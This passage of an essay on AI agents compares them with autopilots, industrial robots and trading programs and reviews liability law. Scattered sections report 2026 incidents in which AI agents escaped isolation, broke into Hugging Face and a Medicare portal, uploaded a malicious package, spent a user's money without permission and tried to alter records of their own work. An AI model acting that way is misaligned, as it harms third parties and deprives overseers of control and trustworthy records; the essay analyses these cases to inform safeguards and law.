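By 1960 some machines had begun to select their own actions, at least in games. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought the public was judging new machines by assumptions that had suited older ones. The older machines had supplied only power, he wrote, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

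Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its games. A simpler program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces it holds, and chooses the move with the highest total. The learning program also examined its past games and changed its weights to match those associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors it could consider but could not foresee its tactics, or even how it would weigh those factors. Wiener concluded that makers do not have completely effective control over such machines.

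Wiener also considered a learning machine in charge of a nation's missiles. Its makers would have to train it on war games because they couldn't use real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

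He also gave a reason why people might not correct the error in time. A machine can work faster than its operators can understand it, so they may be able to stop it without knowing that they should. He likened them to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his limbs.

Wiener's examples mix two problems. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The factory makes no choices, and a better instruction or a person checking the warehouse would prevent the loss. The war-game machine is harder to correct because it also devises the policy that meets its instruction, and its makers may not recognise that policy as dangerous. Wiener compared the second problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence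 and complete subservience do not go together.

Wiener had little evidence. The checkers program could surprise its maker only at checkers, and the disasters he described came from fables and thought experiments. The 2026 incidents support his concern about the purposes given to machines better than his concern about their speed. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was pursuing its assigned research task, but in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI estimated that better monitoring would have given staff time to step in.

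### Is AI nothing new, or the first technology out of human hands?

Calling a technology "non-neutral" can mean quite different things. Danaher's essay discusses both guns, which make killing more likely, and autonomous weapons, which can kill by themselves. Both are reasons to doubt neutrality, but governments would need different rules for them. The table separates three situations that writers often treat as one.

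| Situation | Examples | Who selects the harmful act | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology shapes people's choices | Gun, ultrasound scan, low bridge | A person, from options the technology has altered | A different design, or limits on access |
| Nobody steers a technical system | Dependence on cars, spread of an efficient method | Many people, each for local reasons | Early refusal, or rules that bind all of them |
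| An artefact selects actions | Learning checkers program, AI agent | The artefact, in pursuit of a goal it was given | A different goal, narrower permissions, closer supervision |

One AI system can belong in all three rows. A chatbot may influence what its user thinks is worth asking, its maker may have released it early for fear of a rival, and the same model may choose its own steps when a customer gives it tools.

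Even if no earlier technology was neutral, AI could still be new, because technologies can depart from neutrality in different ways. A low bridge blocks buses in the same way every day, so a bus company that finds another road has solved the problem for good. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can look for another way around it. In the 1970s, disabled Americans campaigned against buildings and buses that shut them out, and designers began to remove the barriers. Redesign worked because a flight of steps cannot adapt to exclude people again after a builder adds a ramp. Developers can redesign an AI agent too, but they then have to check whether it still reaches the unwanted result by other means.

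Some of what Winner learned from bridges and harvesters applies to AI agents. He advised people to examine a design early, before investment and habit fix it in place. That advice is based on how institutions become committed to a design, so it holds whether or not the technology chooses its own actions. It also applies to training, which can reward behavior nobody asked for, as it did at OpenAI.

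Harari's point that AI can make its own decisions does not show that AI is the first technology to escape human control. Ellul thought in 1954 that technology as a whole had already done so. The race to superintelligence that Harari opposes resembles what Ellul described, because a developer who slows down may lose to one who does not. The race can continue without any AI system making a decision, so better supervision of agents would do little to slow it, but an agreement among developers or governments might.

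Some earlier technologies also acted without step-by-step direction. Engineers let autopilots and trading programs make decisions long before they let language models do so. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program onto the early internet that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended. But the Morris worm used only methods he had written. The agents of 2026 worked out for themselves how to get past barriers their developers had set up, and systems of the same general kind can also write software or look up medicine spending. What is new about AI is more likely this combination of improvisation and a wide range of abilities than the absence of human control.

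## What do autopilots, factory robots and trading programs teach about machines that act?

Autopilots, factory robots and trading programs fall between a tool and an AI agent. They select actions from moment to moment, so the first of the four premises, that a person chooses each use, already fails for them. The other three mostly hold. Engineers set the goal and the range of actions in advance, the machine controls only the equipment they connect it to, and it does not search for ways around its limits. These machines have a long record of accidents, and regulators have had time to respond.

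### What is left for the human operator?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about factories and power plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

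Taking over from a machine is hard for someone who rarely does the work. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. People also learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time for this. By then something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

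Monitoring fails for a different reason. Studies of attention have found that even a motivated person can pay close attention to a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, though somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct.

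Bainbridge's most important point for AI is that if a computer is installed because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

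She did not oppose automation, and cited a study in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She recommended regular practice, training in general strategies for unfamiliar faults, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is cheap and simple. She thought engineers should not build a process if a failure could develop within seconds, nobody can build a reliable automatic response, and the consequences would be unacceptable.

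### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner cannot simply shut down in flight. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the inconsistent readings made the autopilot disconnect and switched the flight controls to a different mode, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). This mode had fewer automatic protections against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the two co-pilots the captain had left in charge pulled the nose up, and the aircraft slowed and stalled.

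On Air France Flight 447, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*). The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012). The crew also did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, which BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists among the steps that led to the crash.

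The accident fits Bainbridge's account closely, since the autopilot left the pilots with a rare and confusing problem and only seconds to understand it. But lack of practice was only part of the cause. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and had begun replacing them two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the replacement, a decision it reversed later in 2009. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, partly because of another crash, near Buffalo in 2009.

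In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the automation kept acting when the pilots needed it to stop. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

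Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Bainbridge had warned against this kind of assumption 35 years earlier.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves safety-critical controls without a command from the crew, and it gave the FAA more authority over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

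Engineers could repair MCAS with three rules because it did only one thing. They could list every way it might move the aircraft and check that a pilot could overcome each one. The duty to disclose depends less on that simplicity, because a regulator can ask any developer which systems act without a person's command, even if the developer cannot list everything those systems might do.

### From fences to limits on force

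Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, is usually named as the first person killed by a robot. On 25 January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch castings, and a one-ton machine that retrieved parts from the same rack struck him on the head. The machine had no alarm to warn him it was approaching. In 1983 a jury ordered its manufacturer, Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million.

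Safety standards for industrial robots at first relied mainly on keeping people away. A fence surrounded the robot, and opening the gate stopped it. This works as long as the robot stays in place and people don't need to work beside it. Manufacturers later built lighter robots that could sense contact, and factories wanted people and robots to share tasks.

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It lets a robot operate without a fence if it slows or stops as a person approaches, or if it cannot strike or press anyone too hard. The force limits vary by body part and draw on research into pain. A robot may press on a person's chest with about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load, but on the abdomen with only about 110. A 2025 revision of the main robot standard, ISO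 10218, incorporated these rules.

A force limit on a robot arm would protect a worker equally well if an AI model had planned the movement, provided that the model could not change the limit. But a slow arm that holds a blade can cut someone even within that limit, so safety engineers assess the robot together with its gripper, load and workplace. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, whose power depends on the tools and permissions that a customer gives them.

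### The Flash Crash

Trading programs are closer to AI agents in that they act through networks and affect people who never agreed to deal with them. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures track the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official US report quoted by TraderPlanet.

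High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster, according to CNNMoney (2010). It sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using some manual trading and a program that took account of price and time. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell.

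Between 2:45 and 2:47 the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close, according to slides from two regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010). CNNMoney reported that the index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The regulators' slides show the recovery starting with that pause, and most prices had returned to earlier levels by about 3 p.m. The pause gave buyers time to return, and no person had to decide to stop trading.

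The official report on the 2010 flash crash concluded that automatic selling of a large order can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores price (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The cause is still partly disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Most of the programs involved that day probably did what their owners had set them to do. The sale turned into a crash because the programs reacted to one another, and testing each one alone would not have revealed that.

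### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of an ordinary software mistake. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had stopped using a trading function named Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the function.

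In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old Power Peg switch for another purpose. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

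The old code, Power Peg, then started running on the eighth server. Because it no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion too much of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion too much of others. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

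Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and depended on a person who watched it and knew the limits from memory. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they had no procedure for when to disconnect the system. The whole firm was in the position of Bainbridge's human monitor, who cannot follow the machine and has no clear moment to intervene.

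Knight's failure also shows that a rule achieves little if firms treat it as paperwork. The SEC's market-access rule had already come into force in 2011. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that are plainly mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must also write down their controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify each year that they comply. Knight never considered in its reviews what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. Its chief executive believed he had certified the controls, but the certificate he signed mentioned only "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting the SEC's findings, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

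The European Union went further in MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Firms that use trading programs must set limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages sent, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. When a firm reports a trade, it must identify the person or program that decided to make it.

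These limits reduce the damage from mistakes but do not end them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

### Who was at fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*?

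On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which raised his speed to 62 miles per hour, and then bent down to find a phone he had dropped. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

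A pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), sets out facts that neither side seriously disputed. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic braking. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere, including the two-lane country road where McGee crashed.

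In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver ignores warnings to pay attention. He often got around them by stopping, putting the car in park and starting again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

The evidence against McGee was also strong. He admitted that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have seen this one from at least 1,000 feet away. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

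In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded the victim's parents $59 million for their pain and suffering, and Tesla owed 33% of that, about $19.5 million (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Tesla also owed Angulo $23.1 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to about $243 million.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main arguments about the design, that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Both arguments support hard limits instead of warnings. The post also notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. In most US states, a driver found 67% responsible would recover nothing, so the verdict gives Tesla less reason to protect its own customers than the $242 million award suggests.

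Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, supported by business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

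The jury could divide the fault because McGee had decided to look away and Tesla had decided to let Autopilot run on that road. An AI agent may take an action that neither its user nor its developer chose, and courts will have to decide whether that action counts as a product defect.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Every field above came to rely on limits that do not depend on a person reacting in time. Similar limits are useful for AI agents too, but they are weaker.

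| Field | Limit | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | MCAS may act only once for each event | A cap on repeated attempts | The agent can try a different method |
| Robots | Maximum force on a person's body | Caps on spending, data or computers reached | No single unit measures harm done through software |
| Trading | Price and order limits; a way to cancel all orders | Narrow permissions; a way to revoke them all | Stolen passwords and copied files remain after the agent stops |
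| Driving | Only suitable roads | A list of approved websites and tools | A flaw in an approved site may open a way to others |

Engineers have never had to protect a force limit from the robot it restrains. The program that sold the E-Mini contracts did not look for another exchange when Chicago paused trading. But OpenAI's agents got past their isolation through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. A limit on an AI agent therefore has to be secure against the agent as well as correctly set, and developers should test it as they would a defence against hackers.

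AI agents are also harder to stop than trading programs. A trading firm can cancel its orders because exchanges hold them in a few known places. Switching off Anthropic's Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the computers that had already installed it. An emergency stop for AI agents therefore needs a way to trace and undo what they have already done.

Stress testing is useful for AI agents too, if testers choose the right stress. In trading, the EU could define stress as a multiple of the highest recent volume. The 2026 incidents suggest that AI agents behave worst when they cannot finish a task, since OpenAI's agents faced impossible problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could not reach its assigned target. Developers could make such tasks a standard part of testing, and they should also run many agents together, because the Flash Crash came from programs reacting to one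 another and the Hugging Face attack came from agents that shared messages. A good test can cover most of what a trading program will meet, because the program has a limited number of inputs and outputs, but no test can do that for an agent that can use any website or write its own software.

The rule that a named firm must answer for the machine does not depend on how many actions the machine can take. The SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight wanted the trades. The rule is easy to enforce in finance, however, because all trades on an exchange must go through a registered firm, and the internet has no such requirement. Companies that host AI models could play part of the registered firms' role, but anyone can run an openly published model on their own computers.

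Good records also help whatever the machine is. Search teams took nearly two years to find Air France 447's flight recorders on the ocean floor, and the investigators' explanation depended on them. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) states that the investigation's only purpose was to improve safety, not to assign blame. Flight recorders and trading logs don't have to withstand tampering by the machines they record, but OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own work, so developers should store logs where the agents cannot reach them. An outside body should hold copies too, because companies can lose or withhold data. At the Benavides trial there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

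The repairs that worked best depended on a goal that an engineer could write down in full. The mutual fund's program followed its instruction exactly, but the instruction left out price, so the remedy was to add it. An instruction to an AI agent to find figures on medicine spending leaves out far more, such as a rule against entering private parts of a government website, and nobody can list all the omissions. Developers can train agents to fill such gaps sensibly, but they cannot check the result by reading the instruction, as the fund could have.

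Bainbridge's warning applies more strongly to AI agents than it did to factories. *AI and the ironies of automation* extends it to office workers who supervise agents and step in when something goes wrong. A pilot knows what a working aircraft should do, but a manager may give an agent a task because nobody on the staff can do it. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI tools to get through the agents' transcripts. Human approval is a weak safeguard for such work unless the agent pauses at the few points where a mistake would be hard to undo, and the person has the time and knowledge to refuse.

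## Do rules against misuse work when no person chose the harm?

The rules for autopilots and trading programs mostly deal with accidents. Governments have other rules for technologies that people might deliberately use to cause harm, and AI policy has borrowed heavily from them. These misuse rules depend more than any others on the assumption that a person chooses each use.

### How do dual-use controls work?

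A dual-use item has both peaceful and harmful uses. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, can help make medicine or nerve agent. Banning such pumps would cost industry a great deal, so governments allow their sale but try to keep them from buyers who want them for weapons.

In the United States, an exporter checks whether an item is on the Commerce Department's control list. Whether it then needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The department publishes lists of firms that exporters need special permission to supply, and its officials visit some buyers to check that the goods are where they should be. Exporters must also watch for warning signs. The department's examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers and a customer who declines routine training on a new machine. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows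 that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons.

Reviewers of research also ask whether someone could misuse it. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave out details of their methods in case somebody copied the work, but changed its mind the next year. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one team, obtain an export licence for his paper. Since 2012 US policy has required extra review of biology experiments whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten the public. Reviewers also worry about accidental escape, which laboratories guard against with sealed rooms and protective equipment.

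Rules on chemical and biological weapons also depend on what a person intends or knows. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many chemicals count as weapons or as ordinary supplies depending on what their holder intends to do with them. US law on biological weapons reserves its heaviest sentences for people who hold a germ or toxin for use as a weapon. A lesser offence covers holding a type or quantity with no peaceful justification. Prosecutors need not prove a plan for that offence, but they must still prove that someone knowingly held the material.

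At every step, an official, reviewer or prosecutor looks for a person with a harmful purpose. If no such person exists, they can all do their jobs properly and the harm can still happen. No customer asked for the attack on Hugging Face, so even the most thorough check of OpenAI's customers would have found nothing.

### How did AI policy inherit this assumption?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, borrowed the term "dual-use" for highly capable general models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Another of its examples, a model that evades human control through deception, had little to do with misuse. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called its draft guidance for developers of these models *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.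 The 2025 draft advises developers to work out who might abuse a model, measure how much it would help them, protect it from theft and watch for abuse after release.

AI companies have set many of their own thresholds in a similar way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. But the framework's top level for cyberattacks covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A test for that ability can reveal the risk of an agent attacking on its own as well as under a criminal's direction. Many of the safeguards these thresholds trigger, such as refusing dangerous requests and vetting customers who want fewer refusals, are still aimed at users.

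The US government has also applied export controls directly to AI models. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department used them to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' hacking abilities. According to FindLaw, the administration later partly lifted its export bans on Anthropic models. Such a ban may keep a model from foreign hackers, but it could not have stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its malicious package during Anthropic's own tests. A June 2026 executive order has the same limit, because it tells the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against bad actors who employ AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

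The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from the model itself as well as from misuse. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers also have to study a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including any tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in its position would have.

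Some company frameworks had begun to make the same distinction. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, treated misuse and deceptive behaviour by a model as separate risks.

### One theft, three ways

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to break into a stranger's bank account and take $5,000. The user is a thief, and using an agent changes little about their guilt. When an adult sends a small child to steal, criminal law has long treated the adult as the thief, because the child does not understand the crime.

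Suppose the user asks the agent to raise $5,000 by Friday, and the agent breaks into someone else's account because that is the quickest way. The user wanted money but did not plan to steal. A prosecutor could still succeed by showing that the user suspected the theft and deliberately avoided confirming it. Otherwise the user is probably innocent of theft, but the victim can usually recover the money because civil law requires people to return money they had no right to receive.

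An AI agent has already caused a small harm that no person seems to have chosen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without permission.

Finally, suppose a developer is testing an agent on programming problems. The agent runs short of computing time, finds a stranger's card details on a poorly protected server and uses them to buy more. There is no customer, nobody asked for money, and the developer learns of the purchase weeks later.

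| Control | User orders the theft | User asks for money and the agent steals | Agent steals during a developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty for theft | Falls on the user | Falls on the user only if they knew or chose not to know | Nobody had the intent |
| Checks on customers | May exclude known criminals | Find nothing suspicious | No customer to check |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Can stop the theft | No harmful request to refuse | No harmful request to refuse |
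| Training to avoid illegal means | Gives a further reason to refuse | Can stop the theft | Can stop the theft |
| Spending caps and narrow permissions | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss unless the agent gets round them |
| The bank's fraud checks | Can block the payment | Can block the payment | Can block the payment |
| Developer's duty to take reasonable care | Applies if safeguards were poor | Applies if safeguards were poor | Applies, with no user to share the blame |

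Controls borrowed from dual-use policy fail when the user's purpose is innocent. Training an agent to refuse requests to steal also does less than it seems to, because a model can reliably refuse them and still steal to complete a harmless task.

### Who "accessed" the computer?

US computer-crime law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking, and both prosecutors and victims can use it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing over stolen information must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Another part of the Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they first intentionally accessed it without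 permission.

A developer whose agent breaks into a computer during a test may not have intended the break-in. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's shop, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held that a website can shut out another company even when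 users have given that company their passwords.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August. The Assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for the next step, but the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

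The judges also had reason to read the law narrowly. US courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. If Perplexity had broken the law by helping its users shop, ordinary users might have faced charges of conspiring with it, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (FindLaw), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

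The judges could treat the agent as a tool because somebody was using it. They wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs.

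National Law Review lists facts that might lead to a different result, including an agent that acts without a specific instruction, a company whose own servers contact the website, and an agent that bypasses technical barriers. All three were present when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ruling leaves a court two ways to treat that attack under the Act. It could decide that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, since OpenAI started the agents and ran the computers they worked from. Hugging Face would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which could be hard because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Or the court could decide that nobody accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense, because the agents are not people and no person directed them there, so a law against hacking would not cover the break-in.

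The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, observes that even where a user exists, a software provider that does enough to help its users will at some undefined point become the legally relevant actor. He adds that the ruling may leave users exposed, because the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may test state law on the same point. Dickinson Wright reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which also covers people who knowingly cause access without permission. California has separately barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie, but a plaintiff who relies on a law that requires knowledge still has to prove knowledge.

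### How could the law close the gap?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents. Several proposals would make such lawsuits easier to win.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should apply objective standards to AI programs instead of looking for intent in them. They say AI programs lack intentions as people have them, so a rule that depends on intent could let anyone avoid liability by handing the work to a program. Under objective standards, a court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts, or it can require reasonable care whatever the actor intended. The people and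 companies behind the program would have to meet the standard and pay if the program fell short.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues a newspaper must show that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people. Ayres and Balkin argue that a chatbot has no such fear, so its maker shouldn't benefit from the rule. This reasoning applies less easily to crimes. Courts require a guilty mind before sending a person to prison largely to protect that person, and an executive whose company's agent broke into a bank has as much claim to that protection as anyone else. An objective standard is therefore a better basis for awarding compensation than for sending someone to prison.

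Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), would give AI systems a legal form, so that victims have a defendant to pursue. This could also help courts establish intent. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, based on what their employees knew and did, and they could judge an AI system in a similar way from its records. If a human hacker had written Mythos 5's doubts about publishing its package, they would be damaging evidence, but they are a less reliable guide to why a model acted. Victims could also recover little from a company with an AI system and no money, unless the law required its backers to fund or insure it.

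A related proposal concerns how agents should behave more than who is to blame. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* favours giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. It contrasts this with a simpler method, which treats an AI agent as having broken the law if a person who did the same thing would have broken it. The simpler method may be enough for a developer who wants an agent to avoid illegal shortcuts, because it provides a standard to train and test against. It is also similar to the EU code's approach, which is concerned with agents that disregard the legal duties a person would have in their place.

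Congress has a narrower proposal before it. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which extends the CFAA to the companies and users behind AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main terms:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
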